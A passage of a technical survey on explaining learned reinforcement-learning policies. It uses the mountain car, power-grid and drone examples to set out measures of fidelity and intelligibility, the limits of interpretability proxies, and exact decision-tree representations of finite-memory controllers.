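# Fidelity and intelligibility in explanations of learned decision policies

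## Learned policies and three ways to explain them

A policy is a rule that gives an agent an action, or a probability for each available action, in every situation it can observe. An engineer writes a thermostat's policy by hand, while a learned policy comes from training. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, move simulated robots and dispatch elevators. The capable ones are mostly neural networks, which compute an action from many numerical weights. A person can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do by reading those weights.

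The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such policies understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, whose explanations range from equations and rule lists to short selections of an agent's behaviour. These forms differ in how much of the policy they preserve and how much of it a reader can take in.

### States, actions, rewards

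Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and hands back a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It has to find a policy that collects a high return, meaning the total reward over a run. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is

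R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, set γ to 0.985 over 200 steps in one experiment, so that the last reward weighed about a twentieth as much as the first.

That experiment used a classic test problem, the mountain car. In the version that Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page documents, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07, with positive values pointing right. The agent can push left, not push, or push right. It loses one point per step until the car reaches the flag at 0.5 or the run hits its limit of 200 steps, so the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps. Each run starts with the car at rest between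 −0.6 and −0.4.

The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill. On each step, a push changes the velocity by at most 0.001, while gravity changes it by −0.0025 × cos(3x). At x = 0, where the slope is steepest, gravity reduces the velocity by two and a half times as much as the engine can add, and a car that only pushes right from its starting place stalls partway up and rolls back. Hein and colleagues describe the solution as building up energy by first driving away from the goal.

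### Why one decision in a sequence is harder to explain than one classification

Much early work on explaining AI dealt with classifiers, which label inputs. Unlike a classifier's label, which doesn't affect the next input, a policy's action helps determine the next state and, through it, every later state. The benefit of an action may not appear until dozens of steps later.

Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that methods built for classifiers miss this. Feature attribution, for example, scores how much each input contributed to an output. Applied to a policy network, it may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what follows. Suppose a viewer sees the mountain car push left, away from the flag, and asks why. "Because of its velocity"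 may be correct, but it doesn't resolve the viewer's confusion, because the car pushes left in order to climb later.

Baier and colleagues also separate the agent's decisions from the algorithm that produced them and from the environment in which the agent acts, any of which may need explaining. The puzzled viewer may be missing a fact about the policy, or may just not know that the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. Baier and colleagues add that people readily treat systems that act over time as agents, so an explanation may have to cover intentions, beliefs and capabilities, which hardly anyone would expect in an explanation of a photograph classifier.

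### Fidelity and intelligibility

The original policy is the policy being explained. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the original policy does. A fidelity figure means little without the states it was measured on and the measure used. Intelligibility is how well a given person can understand and use the explanation, so it depends on both the explanation and the reader. A page of algebra may be clear to a control engineer but useless to someone without that training.

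A common way to explain an opaque policy is to build a surrogate, a simpler policy that imitates the original, and show people the surrogate instead. Training a surrogate on the original policy's choices is called distillation. The alternative is to learn a readable policy from the start, so that fidelity is not a concern because there is no original to imitate. Saulières counts 54 works that learn readable policies directly and 34 that build surrogates. Half of those 34 use decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests that end in an action.

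A global explanation covers the whole policy, and a local explanation covers a single decision. Saulières adds an intermediate kind, which covers a stretch of interaction between agent and environment. This kind suits the mountain car well because the car's individual pushes make sense only as parts of a swing.

The suspicion that fidelity and intelligibility conflict predates the present field. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, cite a 1995 paper by Van de Merckt and Decaestecker for the trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility. This trade-off was a practical problem in rule extraction, which tries to turn trained neural networks into readable rules. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented Trepan, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree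 from its outputs. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree. They also let the user cap the tree's size, because in some domains a tree might have to be very large to match the network closely.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, named the "fidelity-complexity trade-off" and showed it most clearly on a network that learned to pronounce English text, where fidelity rose steadily as the decision trees explaining the network grew. But the size of tree needed for a given fidelity also depended on the kinds of tests the tree could use. On a DNA-recognition task, a tree with a single test of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold" matched the network better than far larger trees that could test only one feature at a time.

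Craven also tried Trepan on a learned policy, a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four tests chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 percent of states, depending on the traffic. Most of the disagreements were in states where the network rated stopping and continuing as almost equally good. Percentage agreement counts these errors as heavily as serious ones, so here it understates the tree's quality. It could also overstate the quality of a surrogate whose few errors were all in states where the choice of action mattered a great deal.

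### One small policy at three levels

An explanation can aim to describe a policy exactly, giving the same action as the policy in every state the policy can reach. It can aim to give the main decision rules, a short set of conditions and actions that covers most of the behaviour or its most important part. Or it can present the policy intuitively, using examples, pictures or ordinary language that people grasp easily. The mountain car problem is small enough to show all three on the same policy.

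Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete controller for the task, as part of a study of how to measure interpretability without human subjects. It computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
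- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

These three lines are the exact description of this controller. Kohler and colleagues obtain such small policies by distilling neural networks, so the same lines are only a surrogate for the network behind the controller. Anyone with a calculator can work out what the car will do in any state. It is much harder to see what the coefficients are for, and few readers would guess from them that the car will swing.

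The main rule is roughly "push the way the car is moving". Other methods have produced similar rules. *BASIL* (2025), which evolves short rule lists directly, reports a five-rule mountain-car policy containing the line "if velocity is above zero, push right". In one trial the policy averaged a return of −88.7, or about 89 steps to the flag. Hein and colleagues searched for formulas of increasing complexity, and the simplest one they found applies force in the direction of the car's velocity. It got the car to the top, but better policies did so faster. They rated its complexity at 1, compared with 1,581 for a formula that reproduced their neural network.

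So the rule works as a policy. Three states near the bottom of the valley, all at position −0.5, are enough to test whether it also describes the controller of Kohler and colleagues.

| Velocity | Left score | No-push score | Right score | Controller | Short rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.526 | −0.076 | 0.600 | right | right |
| −0.02 | 0.707 | −0.979 | 0.271 | left | left |
| −0.005 | 0.245 | −0.640 | 0.394 | right | left |

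When the car moves fairly fast in either direction, the rule and the controller agree. When the car drifts left at 0.005, the controller pushes right, against the motion. At this position, the controller pushes left only when the leftward speed exceeds about 0.0088.

This probably holds beyond one set of coefficients. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) reports a rule, extracted from a tree model, that also favours a push to the right when the car is moving very slowly towards the left hill. According to the paper, the car has almost stopped, so a push to the right lets it start gaining momentum.

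The disagreement grows over time, whereas a mistaken label on one photograph affects only that photograph. In a simulation using Gymnasium's equations of motion, the car starts at −0.5 with velocity −0.005. Under the controller, it slows, turns, and is moving right by the sixth step. Under the short rule, it has by then reached −0.553 and is moving left at 0.011, more than twice its initial speed.

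How serious this is for the rule depends on which states one counts. At position −0.5, the short rule agrees with the controller about 92 percent of the time if every velocity in the permitted range counts equally. Agreement falls to about 56 percent if only velocities between −0.01 and 0.01 count, and every run begins in these slow states. At the first step the velocity is exactly zero and the rule gives no answer, whereas the controller pushes right from every permitted starting position. The controller's scores can't be used to estimate how much a wrong push would reduce the return, because they come from a regression on another policy's choices and are not estimates of return. The gap between 0.394 and 0.245 therefore cannot be read the way Craven read the near-ties in the elevator network.

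Comparing the left and right scores corrects the rule and gives a single condition: push right if v is greater than 0.044x + 0.013, and otherwise push left. This gets all three states in the table right and is wrong only where the controller does not push at all, such as when the car is at position 0.3 and moving right at 0.04. The condition is still short, but it has lost the first version's appeal, which was that a person could remember it and see why it made sense. There are evidently many possible explanations between the three equations and the slogan. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) deliberately seeks one for the same task, in the form of a readable policy that accounts for close to 100 percent of an opaque policy's choices, but not necessarily all of them.

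The intuitive presentation is a short film, or a sentence, of a car rocking back and forth in a valley and climbing a little higher each time until it clears the hill. It shows why the car should ever drive away from the flag, which feature attribution left unexplained, and a child can follow it. However, it does not give an action for any row of the table. It would also fit nearly every policy that solves the task, including those that start with a push to the left, whereas this one starts with a push to the right. This makes it hard to fault and gives it high plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful.

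If Besold and Uckelman are right, which of the three is the correct explanation depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. For example, one can explain why a car is red by saying that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, or that red is its owner's favourite colour. They say a reason counts as an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. An engineer who must know what the controller does at low speed near the valley floor can act on the equations and would be misled by the slogan "push the way the car is moving". Someone who wonders why the car is going the wrong way has no use for coefficients. The third condition is hard to apply to the slogan, which is approximately true over most of the range but false in many of the states where a run starts. Which of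 these levels should an explanation of a learned policy aim at, and for whom?

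## Measuring fidelity, intelligibility and the trade-off between them

Choosing between the equations, the short rule and the film requires a rough idea of how inaccurate each one is and how hard it is to understand. Errors are easier to measure, but different measures can rank the same surrogates in opposite orders. Intelligibility is harder to measure because a computer can estimate it only by using a stand-in for the reader.

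### Four measures of fidelity

Let π be the original policy and π̂ the surrogate. The simplest measure takes N states and counts how often the two choose the same action:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the actions match and 0 when they don't. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses this measure for surrogates of game-playing networks. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses it for the policies of simulated drones, counting matches across 20,000 states kept out of the training data.

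The formula leaves open where the states come from. A weighted version makes that choice explicit:

weighted agreement = Σₛ d(s) · 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here d(s) is the share of time steps an agent spends in state s. The choice of weights strongly affects the score. The short mountain-car rule, for example, scored far worse when only slow velocities counted.

Fidelity also depends on which policy generates the states where agreement is measured. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, separates agreement on the states the original visits from agreement on the states the surrogate visits when it is in control. These states differ because a deviating action takes the surrogate into states the original would not have reached. Someone who wants to know what the original does in normal operation needs to measure agreement on the original's states. Bewley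 also allows for a hand-picked set, such as states with a large influence on the return. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly defines fidelity for classifiers as agreement under a stated distribution of inputs, which need not be the distribution used to fit the surrogate.

Weighting by visits gives almost no weight to a rare state, even one where a wrong action would be a disaster. A worst-case measure corrects for this:

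worst-case loss = maxₛ [V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))]

V(s) is the original's expected return from state s. Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a once and then continues as usual. The measure is therefore the largest loss in expected return that could result from taking a single action chosen by the surrogate. It is hard to compute because it requires searching every reachable state, and one obscure state can give a very poor score to a surrogate that is excellent everywhere else.

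The difference in return, J(π) − J(π̂), where J is a policy's average return over many runs, is much easier to obtain, since it only requires running both policies and subtracting. But two policies can earn the same return by making quite different choices. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts logical rules from policies and measures the distance between the rule sets, so that a change of strategy is visible even when the return stays the same.

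Some policies output a quantity, such as a torque, so requiring identical actions would be too strict. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the torques of a network and a decision tree by their mean squared difference and by R², a measure of correlation, and reports return and success rate separately. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "fidelity" differently, for explanations that pick out critical inputs or moments. Researchers remove these and measure how far the agent's performance falls. This tests whether the explanation found something important and involves no second policy.

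### What 98 percent agreement is worth

A surrogate that agrees with the original policy 98 percent of the time at each step is a poor guide to a whole run of 100 steps if its errors are independent. The chance that it matches every step is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If runs continue until the two disagree, the first disagreement comes after about 50 steps on average.

The surrogate's disagreements with the policy can have any effect on the return, depending on where they occur. The surrogate loses nothing if they all involve choices between about equally good actions, like most of those in Craven's elevator network, but it crashes in seven runs out of eight if they occur when a car has to brake.

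Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring states resemble each other and errors tend to cluster. If mismatches occur in blocks of ten steps, a run of 100 steps still contains two on average, but about 82 percent of runs contain none. The same 98 percent fidelity is therefore compatible with very different chances of a perfect run.

There is an exact way to get from disagreements to lost return. For policies that always choose the same action in the same state,

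J(π) − J(π̂) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) · [Q̂(s, π(s)) − V̂(s)]

where Q̂ and V̂ are expected returns with the surrogate in control afterwards, and d(s) is how often the original visits s, with later visits discounted. Wherever the two policies agree, the bracket is zero. The lost return is therefore a sum over disagreements, each counted by how often the original meets it and how much it costs. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which distils networks into programs in the logic language Prolog, uses this identity in place of a bound based only on how often the policies disagree.

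Such bounds are often useless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can collect more than 100. Each bracket can be as large as 100, and the factor 1/(1−γ) is also 100. With 2 percent disagreement, the bound guarantees only that the surrogate loses no more than 200, twice the most any policy could earn.

In Farooq and Iqbal's study, drones move on a 20-by-20 grid for up to 200 steps and try to capture three targets together. Each drone's decision tree agrees with its network in 97.9 percent of states, but if errors were independent across steps, a tree would match its network through a full 200-step run only about 1.4 percent of the time. Their worst-case bound adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the probability of a collision, which makes it uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

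They then ran the networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks' chance of a collision was 0.2 percent, close to the 0.3 percent that a formal check had found for the trees. The other safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The chance of capturing all three targets differed more, at 43.8 percent for the trees and 48.2 percent for the networks. The location of the errors explains this gap. Only 7 percent of the disagreements were in states where another drone was within two cells, while 68 percent were in crowded areas where a drone had at least three neighbours in radio range. The trees are therefore a good guide to collisions and a weaker one to teamwork, a difference that the 97.9 percent figure does not show. The reassurance about the networks' safety also depended on running the networks, since the formal check covered only the trees.

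Agreement and return can diverge completely. Qian and colleagues tested surrogates of a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) did the same in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* for a network that switches connections in a small simulated power grid to keep its lines from overloading. Their surrogates included decision trees, a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, and a random forest, which combines 100 trees.

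| Task | Surrogate | Same action as the original | Return, relative to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Spacecraft | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Power grid | Decision tree | 78.3% | 123.3% |
| Power grid | Random forest | 63.3% | 123.2% |

The two decision trees agree with their original policies almost equally often, but one gets less than half of its original's return and the other gets nearly a quarter more than its original. On the power grid, the forest agrees with the network far less often than the tree does but gets almost the same return. The spacecraft percentages probably exaggerate the differences, because that network was one of the weaker agents in the study, so even a small change in its return is a large percentage.

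High agreement can also be uninformative. One of Qian and colleagues' networks for the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man* took the same action at every step, so every surrogate matched it easily. Researchers should compare a surrogate's agreement with that of one that always predicts the most common action.

### Building a readable agent or explaining an opaque one

The power-grid tree is a better controller than the network it came from, but this does not necessarily make it a good explanation of that network. Bewley argues that researchers regularly confuse how well a tree performs with how well it explains the original policy.

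A 2004 paper by Zhou on extracting rules from classifiers describes the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Rules have high fidelity if they give the same outputs as the classifier, and high accuracy if they give the right outputs. When the classifier gets an input wrong, the rules can either copy the mistake, which raises fidelity, or correct it, which raises accuracy. The dilemma therefore arises whenever the classifier is imperfect. Bewley extends it to policies. There is no list of right actions for an agent, so expected return has to stand in for accuracy. This makes the dilemma worse, because very different policies can earn the same return.

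Bewley, like Zhou, sees no coherent middle ground between optimising for return and optimising for fidelity. Someone who wants to replace the network with something readable should optimise for return and not care about fidelity. Someone who will keep the network and wants to understand it should optimise for fidelity, and has no reason to put the surrogate in control. For this second purpose, a surrogate that outperforms the original is a bad result, because it hides the original's weaknesses.

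Bewley's examples show how easily researchers shift from one aim to the other. In one study of simulated driving, researchers trained trees to copy several policies and judged them by how often they crashed. Medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest ones, even though the largest matched more than 99.9 percent of the original policy's actions on unseen data. A study of a Mario game trained trees to agree with a network and then measured their reward, which levelled off about 30 percent below the network's and did not improve when tree depth increased from six to seven. These results provide little evidence about how well the trees explain the policies.

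On the power grid, the tree kept the system running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, against 37 for the network. An engineer who kept the network and used the tree to learn when the network fails would be too optimistic. Dmitruka and Freivalds also compared which inputs each policy depended on. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on how the grid's elements were connected. They note that such comparisons need caution when inputs are correlated, and that the tree may be easier to audit because grid operators think in terms of connections. The tree's reliance on connections is an advantage in a controller but a defect in an explanation of the network, because it draws attention away from the inputs that mainly drive the network's choices.

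They offer some reasons for the tree's success. The network's training had not fully converged, and it still chose actions partly at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action for the same input. They also trained the tree only on states where some line was above 85 percent of its capacity, so its 100 leaves all dealt with difficult situations. These differences improve control, but the tree doesn't show the network's random choices, which were part of the network's behavior.

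Optimising for reward apparently doesn't always pull a surrogate away from its original. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) trained trees to maximise reward instead of matching as many actions as possible, and reports that both performance and consistency with the original improved. This makes sense because a small tree can't match a network everywhere, and a reward-based objective makes it use its few tests in states where errors lose the most reward. If the original is good, avoiding those errors mostly means copying it. Maximising reward and matching the original conflict in states where the original is wrong, which are the states an auditor most needs to see.

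Training can also use information about reward without giving the surrogate credit for outperforming the original. One method used by Kohler and colleagues weights each state by the gap between the original's expected return there and the return after the worst available action. The surrogate is still trained for fidelity, but copying the original counts more in states where a mistake could greatly reduce the return. Given the spacecraft results, Qian and colleagues instead treat return as their main measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic. This makes sense for choosing a controller, but for choosing an explanation it would favour the logistic regression, which copies fewer of the network's actions and earns about twice its return.

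### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

A surrogate with high fidelity may still be unreadable. The usual standard for readability is simulatability, how easily a person can work out the policy's action from the explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, and points out that this covers both the amount of computation behind a single output and the size of the whole model.

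For the mountain-car controller these are the same, because every decision uses all three equations, with six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. For a decision tree they can differ greatly, because each decision follows only one path from the root to a leaf. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have a depth of 15, so a person could trace any one decision in at most 15 tests, but each tree has about 1,800 tests in total, too many for anyone to keep in mind. For auditing, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to the dangerous leaves.

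This is why Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton concedes that what counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, but human capacities are limited enough that estimates can differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

The number of nodes, leaves or rules is a proxy, an easily computed quantity that researchers hope will track understanding. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe three levels of evidence, with proxies at the bottom, simplified experiments with people in the middle, and experiments in which the intended users do their real task at the top. They argue that proxies are most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

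The standard simplified experiment is the forward simulation test, in which participants see an explanation and an input and predict the output. It gives stronger evidence of intelligibility than a count of leaves because it measures whether readers can use the explanation. If people fail the test with a nine-leaf tree, the tree is not intelligible to them, even though it is small.

The scoring determines what such a test measures. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for *Ms. Pac-Man*, asked them to infer the action in four game states, and marked their answers against the tree's output. This measures whether people can read the tree, and even a perfect score would give no information about the network. Marking the answers against the network's actions would measure fidelity and intelligibility together. For example, a reader who made no mistakes using a tree that agrees with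 its network in 78 percent of states would predict the network's action correctly 78 percent of the time.

### Forty thousand small policies

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare more policies than any group of participants could read. They took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into about 40,000 smaller policies. About 35,000 were for classic control problems such as the mountain car, 5,000 for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games.

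The small policies were of four types, each in several sizes except the linear ones:

- linear policies, like the three equations for the mountain car;
- decision trees that test one input at a time;
- oblique decision trees, whose tests can combine several inputs;
- small neural networks.

They used two proxies to match Lipton's two senses of simulatability. They measured the time a computer needs to produce one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A decision tree can produce each action quickly even if the whole program is large.

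However, both figures depend on how the program is written. In ordinary code, a policy appears as one call to a "predict" function, however much computation the function does, and the software may process whole arrays of numbers at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python that writes out each multiplication and comparison, so that the computer performs them one after another, roughly as a person would. The three mountain-car equations come from such a program. The researchers then time all the policies on the same processors over 100 episodes.

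Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly identical scores even when one had many times more parameters than another, which conflicts with studies in which a tree's size affected how readable people found it. Kohler and colleagues report that with unfolding, the proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. This agreement supports the method less than it seems to, because it was part of the case for unfolding and the user studies did not test these policies.

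The small policies almost always matched the original networks' returns on classic control, but on average they got lower returns on the robots and the Atari games. Small neural networks tended to get the highest returns on classic control, and trees on Atari. When Kohler and colleagues also considered the two proxies, no type of policy offered the best trade-off across all tasks. They also found that a more readable policy sometimes gets a higher return than a less readable one.

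In a follow-up study, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) examined that last finding more closely. They distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, then cut the trees back step by step, measuring the return as they went. In most tasks, the return declined slowly up to a certain point and then collapsed. On Acrobot, however, where the task is to swing up a jointed arm, pruning raised the return for a while, at times above that of the unpruned tree. In another exception, one spacecraft tree had an average return of 233, compared with 149 for its network. Ringer and Tokic suspect overfitting in both cases, meaning that the larger tree or the network had learned quirks of its training data that didn't help elsewhere.

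Performance also does not always fall steadily as a tree shrinks. In a version of the spacecraft task with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90 percent of the network's return, one with 116 leaves about 52 percent, and one with 32 leaves about 78 percent. Returns varied so much between episodes that part of the dip may be noise. Still, someone who stopped pruning at 116 leaves might have wrongly concluded that readable policies fail at this task.

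These studies trade intelligibility against return rather than fidelity. When a small tree gets a higher return than its network, the two must behave differently somewhere. The finding that simplifying a policy need not lower its return is therefore about building readable agents, not explaining the network. Ringer and Tokic accept or reject each cut by its effect on return and do not check whether the pruned tree still behaves like the network.

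Large trees seem harder to avoid when the goal is fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with their networks in 91.2 percent of states at depth 10, 95.4 percent at depth 12 and 97.9 percent at depth 15. Going to depth 20 more than doubled the number of nodes, to about 4,200, and raised agreement by another 0.4 points. Craven found the same pattern in the 1990s. The driving trees that Bewley discusses show both trade-offs, since the largest were the most faithful copies but drove worse than the medium-sized ones.

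### What the proxies cannot show

Kohler and colleagues' two proxies, run time and program size, describe only the surrogate, so fidelity must be measured separately. For example, a program that always pushes the mountain car to the right is one line long and runs almost instantly. It would score close to the best possible on both proxies, though it never reaches the flag and doesn't explain any useful policy.

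They may also be poor measures of human effort. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but most people can compare 0.044 with 0.013 at a glance and need pencil and paper to multiply them. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a measure closely related to the time proxy, the number of operations a model performs on one input. In their example, a path through five tests of a decision tree takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32. They asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of small classifiers by hand. People took longer when there were more operations for every type of model, but their accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees. The other types covered a narrow range of sizes, so the results may understate how well the number of operations predicts accuracy. On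 this evidence, it predicts how long people will take better than whether they will get the answer right.

A count of bytes also doesn't measure whether the parts of a policy mean anything. One path through Qian and colleagues' tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends in action 7. The features are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so a reader can follow the path without learning whether the agent was fleeing a ghost. The Atari policies of Kohler and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a list of the objects on the screen instead of its pixels, but another program has to find those objects, and the score doesn't include that program's size or running time. Ringer and Tokic, who use the number of leaves as their proxy, accept that a larger tree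 with clear attributes may be more readable than a smaller one without them, and say that only studies with users can show which proxies work.

Forward simulation partly shares this problem. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) points out that people can correctly predict the output of a simple enough model without understanding its purpose, its features or even its subject. For example, a person can pass the test on the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree by making three comparisons of numbers. The same is true of tests in which people identify what change in the input would alter the output.

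Proxies also don't measure whether a person can remember a rule. The short mountain-car rule had the advantage of being easier to remember than its corrected version, but the two differ by only a few bytes and two arithmetic operations, which is very small compared with a tree of 1,800 tests.

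## Exact descriptions of a policy

One way to avoid a surrogate's errors is to keep the policy and change only how it is written. The result has perfect fidelity, so only its intelligibility is in question.

Policies stored as tables are the easiest to rewrite. Engineers can compute a controller automatically from a model of a system, and the result is usually a table that assigns an action to each state. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues note in *dtControl 2+ε* (2026) that such tables can have millions of rows. *dtControl* (2020) presents an earlier version of their tool, which turns tables into decision trees while preserving the controllers' correctness guarantees.

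An agent can use a table of states and actions only if it knows which state it is in. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to agents that don't know their state and have to rely partly on memory.

### A mouse that cannot see where it is

Azeem and colleagues use a mouse in a maze as their running example. The maze has a top row with three corridors leading down from it. The middle corridor has cheese at the bottom, and the other two each have a trap. The mouse starts partway down a random corridor. Until it reaches the cheese or a trap, it can sense only which directions are open, so the three corridors, all coloured blue in the example, look the same to it.

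A task is partially observable when different states can produce the same observation. No fixed rule from observations to actions reliably solves this maze. When the mouse sees blue, it has to go up at first and down later, because always going down may lead it into a trap and always going up never gets it to the cheese.

A finite-state controller provides the necessary memory. It consists of a few nodes, each with a table of actions and a table of node transitions. When the controller is in node n and the agent observes z, the agent takes action γ(n, z). The agent then observes z′, and the controller moves to node δ(n, z, z′), which can be n again.

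The mouse's controller needs two nodes. In the first, the mouse goes up on blue, and left on cyan (the top right corner) and yellow (the plain stretches of the top row). The controller changes to the second node when the mouse sees green (the top left corner) or white (the junction above the cheese). From then on, the mouse goes right on green and yellow, and down on white and blue. The current node therefore records only whether the mouse has reached the left corner or the junction.

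### From tables to trees

In the tables, each observation is a row of seven yes-or-no values. Four show which directions are open, and the other three show whether the mouse has entered the maze, is in a trap or has reached the cheese. Azeem and colleagues replace every table with a decision tree.

They first treat each node's two tables as datasets. In the action dataset, the input is an observation and the label is an action. In the transition dataset, the input is the current and next observations together, and the label is the next node.

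A learning algorithm then builds a tree from each dataset. If all the examples have the same label, it creates a leaf with that label. Otherwise it chooses a yes-or-no test, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats the procedure on each part. It compares tests by entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of examples with label i. Entropy is 0 if all the labels are the same and 1 if there are two equally common labels. The algorithm chooses the test for which the entropies of the two parts have the lowest sum.

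Here are the four observations the mouse can make in the second node before it reaches the cheese:

| Observation | Down open | Left open | Right open | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | yes | no | yes | right |
| Yellow | no | yes | yes | right |
| White | yes | yes | yes | down |
| Blue | yes | no | no | down |

Testing whether left is open groups yellow with white and green with blue. Each pair contains one "right" and one "down", so the entropies add up to 2. Testing whether down is open separates yellow from the rest. Yellow has an entropy of 0, and the other three observations, with one "right" and two "downs", have an entropy of about 0.92. Testing down is therefore better than testing left, and testing whether right is open does equally well. Two more tests are enough to give every leaf a single action.

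Tree-learning programs usually stop before they fit every example, to avoid overfitting. Here the table already lists every input that matters, so Azeem and colleagues let each tree grow until it makes no errors. The resulting trees may not be the smallest exact ones. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) notes that finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in general.

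The trees show some facts that are hard to find in the tables. None of the maze's trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so that information doesn't affect its decisions. The transition trees also use only the next observation, not the current one.

The tree for the four rows above has three tests and four leaves, so it is no shorter than the table. This helps explain why action tables shrink so little. On a first set of 11 benchmark problems, the action tables had on average 1.7 times as many rows as the trees had nodes. In one problem, the trees were larger than the tables, with 740 nodes for 627 rows. The transition tables had on average 13.5 times as many rows as the trees had nodes, and in the most extreme case, 1,381 nodes replaced 121,837 rows. Transition tables are far more redundant because they list pairs of observations, and many pairs lead to the same next node.

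The reductions were smaller on a second set, of 29 controllers, at 5.54 times for transitions and 1.66 times for actions. Three of these controllers raise the transition average because they have only one node, so every entry in their transition tables is the same and each table shrinks to a single leaf. Without them, the average is about 3.8.

The problems in the second set come from *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for learning a finite-state controller from a policy computed by other software. Translating the controller into trees changes none of its actions, but doesn't guarantee that the controller matches the policy it was learned from. The same would be true of a controller extracted from a neural network.

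Azeem and colleagues use tree size as a proxy for how explainable a tree is. By that measure, some of their exact descriptions are still far too large for a person to understand. The transition trees for one pursuit problem have 14,003 nodes, although the tables they replace are 21 times larger.

### Skip transitions

Some controllers can be made smaller still because of how software constructs them. The software starts from the target and works backwards. It first finds a policy that is guaranteed to reach the target from some observations. It then finds a second policy that reaches either the target or one of those observations, where the first policy takes over. Each round adds a node to the controller.

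If there are ten nodes, n₀ to n₉, node n₉ may have to hand over to any of the nine earlier nodes, and node n₈ to any of eight, and so on. In the worst case, the transition trees have to distinguish 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 labels.

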